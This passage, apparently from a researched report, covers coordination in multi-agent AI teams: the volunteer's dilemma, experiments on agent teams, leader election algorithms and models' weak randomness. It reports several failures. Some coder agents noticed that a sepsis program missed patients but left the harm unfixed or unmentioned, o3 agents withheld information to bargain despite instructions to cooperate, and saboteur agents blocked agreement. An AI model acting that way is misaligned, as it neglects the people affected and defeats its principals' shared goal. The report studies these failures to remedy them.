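and nobody helps with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup> = (*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>.

Each player therefore faces the same chance, *c*/*b*, that none of the others will help, whatever the size of the group. If the cost of helping is a fifth of the benefit, that chance is 20%. With two players, each helps 80% of the time, so nobody helps in 4% of cases. With ten players, each helps only 16% of the time, and nobody helps in about 17% of cases.

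Agents with a shared goal arrive at the same formula as these self-interested players. Let *b* be the value of the job to the whole team, and let the team's result be *b* if anyone helps, minus *c* for each helper. One more helper adds *b* only if all the others hold back, which has probability *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and always subtracts *c*. The expected gain equals the loss when *bq*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*, the same condition as before. This value of *q* also gives the highest average result the team can get if all members follow the same rule and choose independently.

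For a job worth 5 to the team and a cost of 1 per helper, the best shared rule gives these results:

| Agents | Chance that each helps | Nobody helps | More than one helps | Helpers on average | Team's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 58% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2% | 20% | 48% | 1.6 | 2.4 |

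The same rule therefore sometimes sends too many helpers and sometimes sends none. Ten agents send 1.6 helpers on average, but they send exactly one only about a third of the time. They would do better if nine of them were switched off and the tenth always went.

Good will still makes a difference, because an agent that cares about the team counts everyone's benefit in *b*, not just its own. Suppose a job takes effort worth 1 unit and benefits each of ten agents by 5 units, or 50 in total. Ten selfish agents would leave it undone 17% of the time. Ten agents that cared about the whole team would leave it undone only 1.3% of the time, but an average of 3.5 of them would volunteer for a job that needs only one.

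People don't follow the theory exactly. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but they typically do not find that larger groups are more likely to go without a volunteer, which fits the surveillance footage. Agents that calculated the equilibrium correctly might do worse than people here.

Having agents first offer to help, then choosing one volunteer to do the job, would help a team with a shared goal much more than it helps selfish players. Bergstrom (2012) considers this arrangement in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*. Among selfish players, a larger group is still more likely to end up with no offers, since each would rather someone else did the job. But if agents share one payoff and lose nothing by offering, all of them should offer every time. The team then only needs a way to choose one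 of the volunteers.

### One manager and eight coders

A team can also leave a job undone because the plan didn't assign it to anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided a programming project among eight coders, one part each. The manager could read the shared files but not change them, and the coders could not message each other.

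In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, and a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the cases.

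In a second task, the program had to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. It was supposed to attract at least five million views while keeping misinformation to 5% of the list. The 50 most-viewed articles were 72% misinformation, so these goals conflicted too.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each set-up about 30 times per model. They scored safety as the share of sepsis cases that a program caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The teams scored lower than single agents by the following number of percentage points:

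| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

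Less safe programs were usually cheaper or more popular, so the gaps mostly reflect a different balance between the two goals, not just worse programming by the teams. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance as the right one because one fully informed decision-maker chose it.

### Why the teams missed more patients

To find the cause, the researchers used another model to check the agents' transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program missed sepsis patients, or tried to fix it. The model had to support every "yes" with a quotation. Teams tended to do all three less often than single agents. Some coding agents noticed the harm but called it another agent's job, argued that it didn't need fixing, or carried on without mentioning it.

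Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on sepsis. The gap shrinks to 18 points after adjusting statistically for whether anyone tested the program, to 17 after also adjusting for whether anyone noticed the harm, and to 4 after then adding whether anyone tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that this figure does not measure cause and effect, because they assigned the set-ups at random but only observed the behaviours. Most of the reduction also comes from the last step, attempting to fix the program, which is very close to the result itself. Testing and noticing alone account for about 30%.

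The explanation has much weaker support on the news task. The same three behaviours account for only 16% of a 12-point gap there, and this result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). Agents in ordinary teams noticed the harm in about 7% of news runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs. The study does not identify what causes the rest of the news gap.

These coders' position differed slightly from that of players in the volunteer's dilemma, because they had different assignments and none covered the safety of the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assignment is sensible, since developers train agents to follow instructions closely and an agent that oversteps can do harm. CooperBench and similar experiments include many examples of agents damaging each other's code. But if every coder keeps to its own part, no one looks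 after the program as a whole.

### A safety lead and a written specification

Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by separate reviewers, by fellow coders and by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped with some models, but not consistently.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not close the gap either, perhaps because each could still expect another to act. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager also did not close it, and that rule does not address problems that no coder has noticed.

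Naming one of the eight coders as safety lead worked better. This agent had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal, and it could change any file to do so, whoever had written it. It had authority only over safety and did not assign tasks to the other agents.

In another version, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and every coder received a copy. On the sepsis task, average scores rose above those of the ordinary team by these amounts:

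| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 |
| Safety specification | 15 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |

The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead tested and repaired the program more often. The specification hardly changed how often teams did so, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious in its own part.

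On the sepsis task, only the combination reliably brought teams to the level of single agents. It also worked most reliably on the news task, bringing four of the five models within a few points of a single agent and leaving Opus 4.6 about 8 points short. A safety lead alone added less than 2 points there.

In a third test, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for dubious requests such as getting around sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and a single agent was smaller even without the lead. All five models were Claude models, so the results don't show whether a safety lead would help agents from other companies as much.

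In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) use a similar name for conformity, which is a different problem from a duty that no agent takes on. They showed models a wrong answer that simulated peers appeared to endorse. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one test fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 held to its own reasoning throughout. Having a safety lead would not obviously prevent this kind of conformity.

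### When sharing is free

All of this assumes that the agents pursue the shared goal. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested that assumption in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a game in which agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agent held each piece, and an agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

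The best strategy is to ask for everything needed, answer every request and hand in each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks. The model o3 completed only 17% as many, while o3-mini, a weaker model from the same company, completed 50% as many.

A low score could mean that agents would not share or that they did not know how to play. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent every useful request and the agents decided whether to answer, so a low score points to unwillingness. In the other, software answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and hand in their tasks, so a low score points to inability.

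| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it. By contrast, o3 played almost perfectly when it did not depend on other copies of itself to share. It also seems to have been unwilling to share, since about 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and agents gained nothing by trading.

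The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is weaker. In the ordinary game it answered 95% of requests, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding. Yet its output fell by two thirds when software took over the requests, which should have made the game easier. Its agents then handed in only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95%. The stream of automatic requests may have distracted them, so this version of the game probably does not measure willingness alone.

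Yadav and colleagues also tried three fixes. One spelled out the best strategy in three short rules, which doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. Another paid the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it sent, which nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. An agent that cared only about the group's total would already have had every reason to share, so this large an increase suggests that o3 was partly pursuing its own revenue.

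The game may have encouraged this by showing every agent what each one had earned. The third fix hid those earnings, along with public notices and the agents' own earlier notes. Output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5-mini but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have used the public information to coordinate.

Despite instructions to share a goal, some agents did not act as if they shared one. This failure differs from diffusion of responsibility because only one agent held each piece of information at the start of the game, so it was clear who had to send it.

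### Newer models and costly warnings

The models in that experiment date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested more recent models in a two-agent game. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a fee and give up the reward for a small task of its own. It can then post a warning.

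With the game's standard rewards, the two agents do better if both check for each other, as long as the fee is below 0.30. A selfish agent whose partner checks would stop checking at 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol checked 99% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40, so it kept helping at fees well above the one at which a selfish agent would stop. Claude Opus 4.8 always checked when checking was free, and 46% of the time at 0.30. Claude Fable 5 checked just 56% of the time when checking was free, and its teams never succeeded.

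Malenfant then gave the agents scripted partners and varied how much of the team's reward each agent would receive. Nearly every answer showed that the models understood which choice would give them more reward. Sol always checked when doing so would leave it slightly better off and never when it would leave it slightly worse off. Opus 4.8 checked in 46% of the cases where checking would leave it worse off, and Fable 5 in 98%. They sometimes explained that they accepted the loss to protect the other agent.

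Fable 5 was thus the least helpful of the three models in one version of the game and the most helpful in the other, so a model's willingness to help depends heavily on the set-up. The second version gave Sol its own payoff to maximise, so its strictness there is not good evidence of ill will. Nor does it show how Sol would treat a teammate if they shared a single payoff.

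## How identical agents can elect a leader

A leader could send one of the three drones on the pad to the roof, one to the bridge and one to the hillock. But the drones first have to choose the leader, which is also a splitting game because exactly one drone must take the role.

In a leader election, the team must never have two leaders at once, but it must eventually have one. It could easily meet only the first requirement by never choosing a leader, or only the second by having every agent declare itself leader. The other agents must also learn who won, or they will not know whose decisions to follow.

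### Why identical agents stay identical

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical agents in a ring cannot elect a leader if they all follow the same fixed rule, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance. In a ring, each agent exchanges messages only with its two neighbours. Three drones that are all in radio contact form a ring of three. *Leader Election*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, gives a short proof:

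1. All the agents start in the same state, which means that their memories have the same contents.
2. Because they are in the same state and follow the same rule, they all send the same messages.
3. Each agent therefore receives the same messages as every other agent.
4. Each agent uses the same rule to update the same state with the same messages, so they all end the round in the same new state.

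If identical agents in a ring run the same deterministic program and start in the same state, then in every round they send the same messages, receive the same messages and enter the same new state, so they never become different. If one of them declares itself leader, all the others do so in the same round. A ring of five therefore ends up with no leader or with five, even if every agent knows the ring has five members. The proof assumes the agents act in step. Agents that run at different speeds may end up in different states, but a rule that relies on this will fail whenever they happen to run at the same speed.

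The shape of the network can distinguish one agent from otherwise identical ones. In a star, where one agent is connected to all the others and they are connected only to it, the agent in the middle can recognise its position and take the lead.

Yuan and colleagues saw language models get stuck this way in their item-collecting game. With the models' randomness turned off, two agents kept choosing the same item and revising their choices in the same way. They never completed a run, even with the labels "Leader" and "Follower".

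### Electing by name

If every agent has a different number, the team can make the agent with the highest number its leader, but the agents first have to find out which number is highest. In 1979 Ernest Chang and Rosemary Roberts published a simple way to do this in a ring where messages travel only clockwise. Each agent sends its number to the next agent, which passes on any number higher than its own and discards any lower one. An agent that gets its own number back is the leader. Only the highest number can travel all the way round, because the agent that holds it discards all the others.

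Suppose five agents start at the same time. The number of messages depends on how they are arranged:

| Number | Messages if the clockwise order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Messages if the clockwise order is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 15 |

In the best order, every number except 5 goes straight to an agent with a higher number, which discards it. In the worst order, 4 passes through agents 3, 2 and 1 before agent 5 discards it. In either case, agent 5 then sends an announcement round the ring, which takes five more messages. With *n* agents, the election takes between 2*n* − 1 and *n*(*n* + 1)/2 messages before the announcement. For a hundred agents, that is between 199 and 5,050 messages, with an average of about 519 if the order is random.

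This method fails if an agent crashes and breaks the ring. The bully algorithm, which Hector Garcia-Molina described in 1982, handles crashes but needs every agent to be able to message every other. Suppose agent 5 is the leader and crashes, and agent 2 notices:

1. Agent 2 sends an election message to agents 3, 4 and 5. Agents 3 and 4 answer, so agent 2 drops out.
2. Agent 3 sends an election message to agents 4 and 5. Agent 4 answers, so agent 3 drops out.
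3. Agent 4 sends an election message to agent 5 and gets no answer within the time limit.
4. Agent 4 tells agents 1, 2 and 3 that it is the leader.

If agent 5 recovers, it takes the leadership back, which is how the algorithm got its name. The method relies on every message arriving within a known time. If agent 5 was only slow, it may still be giving orders when agent 4 takes over, and the team then has two leaders.

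A developer can easily number the agents when starting them. Letting the agents name themselves is riskier because copies of a model tend to choose the same names.

### Electing by chance

Agents without names can draw lots. Suppose three agents each draw a whole number from 1 to 10, and the highest number wins. A particular agent wins with the number *k* if both of the others draw less than *k*, which has probability ((*k* − 1)/10)². Adding this up over the ten equally likely values of *k*, and over the three agents, gives the chance of a unique winner:

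3 × (0² + 1² + … + 9²)/1,000 = 3 × 285/1,000 = 85.5%.

If agents tie for the highest number, all three draw again. The chance that they still have no leader is 14.5% after one draw, 2.1% after two and 0.3% after three. Widening the range helps even more, since a single draw from 1 to 1,000 produces a unique winner 99.85% of the time.

Angluin's proof does not apply to this method because the agents' states differ as soon as they draw different numbers. But the method cannot guarantee a leader by a fixed deadline, since the agents might draw the same numbers every time. In *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026) study identical users who must use a shared, possibly noisy channel to take distinct roles. For any given number of transmissions, they derive a minimum chance of failure that holds for every method all the users follow alike, including randomized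 ones.

The agents also need to know how many of them there are. Otherwise, an agent whose number is the highest it has seen cannot tell whether it has heard from everyone.

### Whether language models can draw lots

Language models are bad at picking random numbers unaided. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, prompted GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 10. It returned 7 in 97% of 200 calls. If three agents drew lots this way, all three would pick 7 about 91% of the time, so fewer than one draw in ten would produce a unique winner. When prompted for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52%. Models from five other families also favoured particular numbers.

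Newer models can have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 3.1 Pro to inspect one of four servers, A to D, with equal probability. In 1,024 separate calls, it chose C 70% of the time, B 30%, and A or D almost never. If three agents each drew a letter with these odds and whoever had the letter latest in the alphabet won, there would be a single winner about 19% of the time, compared with 66% for fair draws.

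Making word choice more random does not fix this. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, far above normal levels, but the numbers were still not uniform and the models often failed to answer in the required form. Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. In three model families, versions without this training came closer to the requested odds, though they were not reliable either.

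An election only needs numbers that rarely match. A long string of characters might therefore work even if some characters are more common than others. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested favoured some characters when it wrote "random" 16-character strings. This does not rule the method out, because the test measured how often each character appeared, not how often two whole strings matched.

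Short numbers are risky because two agents may pick the same one. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript in which agents running on o4-mini had to sort themselves into groups. One agent suggested that each pick a number as its priority to decide who would choose first. It picked 42, and the others replied with 1, 7, 17, 17 and 43, so two agents were tied.

A model that can run code can use a proper random-number generator, but this can fail too. A generator calculates its numbers from a starting value called a seed, so two generators with the same seed produce the same numbers. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run code, the models usually set no seed, and the software environment seems to have used the same seed each time. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped when they followed the instruction. But draws made at almost the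 same moment could still favour certain numbers, which is a serious weakness for identical agents that start together.

It is safer to use the operating system's source of randomness, which draws on unpredictable hardware events, or to give each agent a different random number from outside. Gu and colleagues found that capable models could reliably turn a supplied random number into a fair choice. However, a developer who can give each agent a different random number can just as easily give each one a different name.

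### Terms, votes and random timeouts

Many databases elect leaders with Raft, an algorithm by Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each beginning with an election. While a leader is working, it regularly sends the other members a short message called a heartbeat. Each member waits a random time, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds, for the next heartbeat. If none arrives, the member starts a new term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Members vote only once per term, for the first suitable candidate that asks, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of the whole team to win.

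No term can have two leaders, because in a team of five each would need at least three votes and the team has only five. If candidates split the vote and none gets three, the team starts another term. Random timeouts make repeated splits unlikely, because one member usually asks for votes before the others have stopped waiting.

Suppose agent A leads a team of five when the network splits, leaving A and B on one side and C, D and E on the other. C, D and E stop receiving A's heartbeats. C's timeout expires first, so it starts a new term and wins with three votes. A may still believe it is the leader, but Raft accepts a decision only after a majority has recorded it, and A can reach only B. When the connection returns, A sees the higher term number and steps down.

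If A had been on the side with three members, it would have remained leader, and the other two could not have elected anyone. A team of four that splits evenly cannot elect a leader on either side. For this reason, teams that use Raft usually have an odd number of members. A fourth member does not help a team of three survive more crashes, since a team of four needs three votes to elect a leader and can still lose only one member.

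### An old leader that still acts

Raft protects the team's shared record from an old leader, but it cannot by itself stop that leader from acting outside that record. Suppose drone A, the leader, decides to send drone C to the bridge but freezes before giving the order. The others elect drone B, which sends C to the roof. When A recovers, it does not yet know that B has replaced it, so it gives its old order and diverts C from the roof.

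One defence is to give the leader a lease that, like a claim on a task, expires unless the leader renews it. If A's lease lasts 60 seconds, A must stop leading after that time unless it has renewed the lease, and the others wait at least that long before they choose B. This works only if the agents' clocks run at nearly the same speed. It can still fail if A checks that its lease is valid, freezes for two minutes, and then gives the order without checking again.

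Numbered permissions close this gap. Each new leader receives a higher number than the last and attaches it to every order. If A has number 33 and B has 34, a drone that has received an order from B will refuse any later order from A. An old order can still get through if it arrives before the drone has heard from B, so B should send its number to every drone before it assumes that A's orders will be refused.

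The check has to happen wherever the order takes effect. A drone or a file server can compare two numbers, but a member of the public who gets an email from an old leader can't tell that another agent has taken over. Messages like this need to pass through software that checks the number first.

### Slow or crashed

In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no fixed rule can guarantee agreement if messages can take any amount of time and even one agent may crash. Choosing a leader requires this kind of agreement. A rule that always names agent 1 would produce agreement, but it would leave the group without a working leader if agent 1 has crashed.

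Agreement is difficult because the agents cannot tell a slow member from a crashed one. Suppose they must agree on 0 or 1. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson show that some starting positions leave both results possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive. To reach a decision, some agent must take a step that rules out one of the results. But the other agents must be able to decide without that agent, in case it has crashed. So the messages can always arrive in an order that keeps both results possible, and the agents may never decide.

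*Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026), which promotes a way around the theorem, stresses that it applies to a specific model of a network and is not a law of nature. The theorem allows methods that almost always finish, or that finish once messages start to arrive on time. Raft never elects two leaders in one term, however late the messages are, but in a bad enough network it might keep holding elections without a winner. In the bully algorithm, a late message can produce two leaders. For the drones, a short time without a leader is usually less harmful than two sets of orders.

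### Elections held in conversation

Language models that have to invent an election procedure as they talk sometimes fail to elect a leader. Grötschla and colleagues placed agents in networks of 4, 8 or 16, where each could message only its neighbours. At the end, each agent had to say whether it was the leader, and the team succeeded if exactly one said yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 96%, Llama 4 Maverick in 56% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 19%. In larger networks, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded less often as the number of agents grew, and almost never with 100.

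Each agent had a unique name, so the agents were not truly symmetric. They could have agreed that the agent with the alphabetically first name would lead, and each could have passed on the alphabetically first name it had heard so far. The researchers allowed more than enough rounds for that name to reach everyone. But the agents had no such rule at the start, and across all the tests they sometimes agreed on a strategy too late or followed one without telling their neighbours. All of these models are now old, and the best of them already did well in small networks, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would fail.

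*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports elections in which groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents voted repeatedly to choose a leader. The groups ran on models from three to five families, and each agent could message two others per round. They had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least three quarters of the votes. When the agents could see each other's model family, they tended to vote with their own. Elections then took about 1.4 times as many rounds, and groups of 12 or 25 succeeded about 15% less often.

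The agents also split by label when the researchers shuffled the family names or replaced them with colours, so the labels themselves caused most of the division. Individual names help a team elect a leader, but shared labels can divide it into camps. The voting rule made these camps more harmful. In Raft, members vote for the first suitable candidate that requests their vote, so candidates don't have to persuade them.

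### Keeping the election out of the model

These experiments suggest that ordinary software should run the election and give the language model only the result. The harness around each agent can store the agent's number, send heartbeats and count votes as a database would, so the same proofs apply. If the agents share a reliable server, they may not need to exchange messages, because the same kind of atomic claim that reserves a task can also reserve the role of leader.

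*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* provides some evidence for this division of labour from a related problem, in which agents must agree on a value even though some of them are saboteurs. Adding a classical algorithm that filters the values an agent receives restored agreement in networks where every agent could reach every other, and improved it in some other networks.

The proofs do not cover what the model does after the election. The leader's harness may keep sending heartbeats while its model repeats the same useless step, so the team would keep a leader that makes no progress. A model may also fail to follow the leader. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that classical methods make a decision permanent, whereas language-model agents keep revising their answers as they read each other's reasoning. The harness therefore has to store the election result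 and refuse orders from any agent but the leader.

The basic methods also assume that every member follows the protocol. In Chang and Roberts's ring, an agent that falsely reports a number higher than all the others wins. In Raft, suppose A and B vote for A, C and D vote for C, and E votes for both. Each candidate then has three votes, and the term has two leaders. E could do this by mistake, because a model that casts votes itself could forget that it had already voted.

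More robust methods exist for teams with saboteurs, but they require more members and more messages. Conversation alone can't replace these methods. Berdoz and colleagues added one to four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents that had to agree on a number, and even one saboteur made agreement much rarer. The saboteurs mostly stopped the group from deciding and seldom led it to a wrong number.

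None of these methods is designed to find the agent best suited to lead, since a high number or a short timeout has nothing to do with good judgement. Raft excludes candidates whose record of past decisions is out of date, but it does not assess whether they are likely to make a good decision next. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, warn that a team with a leader can settle on the leader's weak answer. In their own system, several evaluators score every agent's answer instead.

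Agents can also vote on merit. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents with different social profiles elected leaders, and those whose profiles favoured the group's reward won most often. Such a vote takes longer and can split, so a team may want to use Raft to choose a leader quickly and replace it later if another agent proves better at the job.

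## Whether a leader improves the team's results

An election can give the drones exactly one leader, but that does not mean they will rescue people any faster. The evidence on this is easy to misread, because researchers and developers use "leader" and similar words for four different arrangements:

- Preassigned tasks: someone divides the work before it begins. An operator sends one drone to the roof, one to the bridge and one to the hillock, and no drone directs another in the air.
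- A leader: one agent directs the others while they work, and can change the plan when a battery runs low.
- A single coordinator: one agent handles every request itself, as if one program flew all three drones.
- Shared priorities: every agent knows which jobs come first and acts on that without taking orders.

Any of these can help a team, but only the second depends on an agent that is good at directing others. Some results that seem to favour leaders come from tests of the other three.

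### Tasks divided in advance

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents twenty programming subtasks, each a single function with a full description and its own tests. All agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In the first experiment, each agent received its list of subtasks before work began. In the second, the agents claimed subtasks as they went.

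How much a team can gain depends on how much of the work can happen at the same time. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, sets the limit. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *s* agents, the team can be at most

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast as one agent. Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes for a project, and 90 of those minutes are work that a team can divide. Five agents need 10 minutes for the indivisible part and 90/5 = 18 minutes for the rest. They finish in 28 minutes, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. However many agents join, the project still takes at least 10 minutes, so the team can never be more than ten times as fast.

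To test this, Mieczkowski and colleagues varied how many subtasks formed a chain, with each step depending on the one before. Preassigned teams gained most from extra members when nearly all the subtasks were independent, and almost nothing when 16 of the 20 formed a chain. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern, although the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams fell well short of the predicted limit even on independent subtasks.

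The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. The March preprint gives these medians:

| Measure | Preassigned teams | Self-coordinating teams |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Gap between the slowest agent and the average, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

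The typical self-coordinating team was slower than one agent working alone. Its members edited the same files at once, overwrote each other's functions and started subtasks before the earlier steps were ready. In one run, three agents claimed the first subtask, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three.

Self-coordinating teams did lose less time to slow members, because a fast agent could pick up work that a slow teammate had not started. The overall speeds already include this advantage. They probably also overstate how fast the self-coordinating teams were, since Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that did not finish in time and left out those that kept failing. All 91 repeated runs were by self-coordinating teams.

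Some teams were not worthwhile even when tasks were divided in advance. On the chained subtasks, preassigned teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. Agents with nothing to do kept writing messages. In one Gemini run, an idle agent said it would stand by and "cheer them on", and 45% of the replies achieved nothing.

No agent led any of these teams. Before timing began, a program divided the subtasks using a list of their dependencies and gave each chain of dependent subtasks to a single agent. An elected leader would have to spend some of the team's time working out the dependencies itself, and could get them wrong. The experiment therefore supports settling assignments early when the tasks are known. An operator who knows where all three flood victims are can settle assignments early, but those assignments will not cover a fourth person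 whom the drones find later.

### A lead for agents with different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested leaders that direct other agents during the work. The agents shared a goal only partly, because each served a different user and all the users drew on the same limited resource. The study compared this setup with a single coordinator that served every user.

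In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had computing jobs that would start automatically overnight, and their shared token budget was too small to run all the jobs. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. If no agent stopped any jobs, all 92 would run side by side and use up the budget after about five hours, with each job about a third done. The same budget could have covered all 40 tests for an important product launch (72 million tokens) and five of the ten runs for a research paper (27 million).

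Paliskara and colleagues scored each group by the value of its finished jobs, as a share of the best possible value. With Claude Opus 5, teams reached 30% and the coordinator reached 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, teams reached 12% and the coordinator reached 32%. Teams whose agents could not message each other scored lower still, at 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, and the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell from 82% to 25%. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, but the small and large teams also faced different scenarios. Since each agent served one user, it also had a reason to leave that user's jobs running and wait for other agents to cancel theirs.

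The researchers then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it gave advice. They tried this with the two Claude models, and every version beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, every version beat the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8, though not in groups of 16.

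This is the best evidence that a leader helps, but the leads also had a clear objective. Even their basic instructions told them to use tokens on the jobs that would bring the greatest benefit per token, without aiming for equal shares. The coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone", while the agents in the leaderless teams had only their own users' requests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the objective, which a developer could give to every agent without appointing a lead.

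### When shared priorities are enough

Another setting in *Worse Together* separates the two explanations better. Four users each wanted a correction included in a program's next release. Each correction first had to pass automatic checks, which the agents ran on one or two shared machines. In the hardest scenario, the checks needed 130 minutes of machine time and only 105 were available, so the best plan was to drop the least important correction. The table shows how much of that plan's value each set-up achieved.

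| Set-up in the hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order and to drop the last correction | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead told the order | 45% | 67% |
| Team and lead told the order, and lead drops the last correction | 95% | 96% |

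Adding a lead without guidance made both teams worse. Opus 5 agents did very well without a lead once they all knew the order of priority, but their score fell to 45% when a lead was added. It recovered when the lead was required to use its first message to drop the last correction. This suggests that the lead had been slow to give something up, which was the one decision that mattered.

Averaged over all three scenarios, Opus 5 agents that knew the order achieved 96% without a lead, and the best version with a lead achieved 97%. Sonnet 5 agents also needed the rule about dropping the last correction, and with it they achieved 98% without a lead. That rule helped Sonnet 5 a lot but seemed to hurt Opus 5. Most of these versions ran only about five times per scenario, so the exact figures are unreliable.

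Shared priorities worked here partly because each agent was already responsible for its own correction. They would not be enough for identical drones, which would all fly to the roof if the roof were the top priority. Someone also has to set the order of priorities, and in this experiment a release manager outside the team did.

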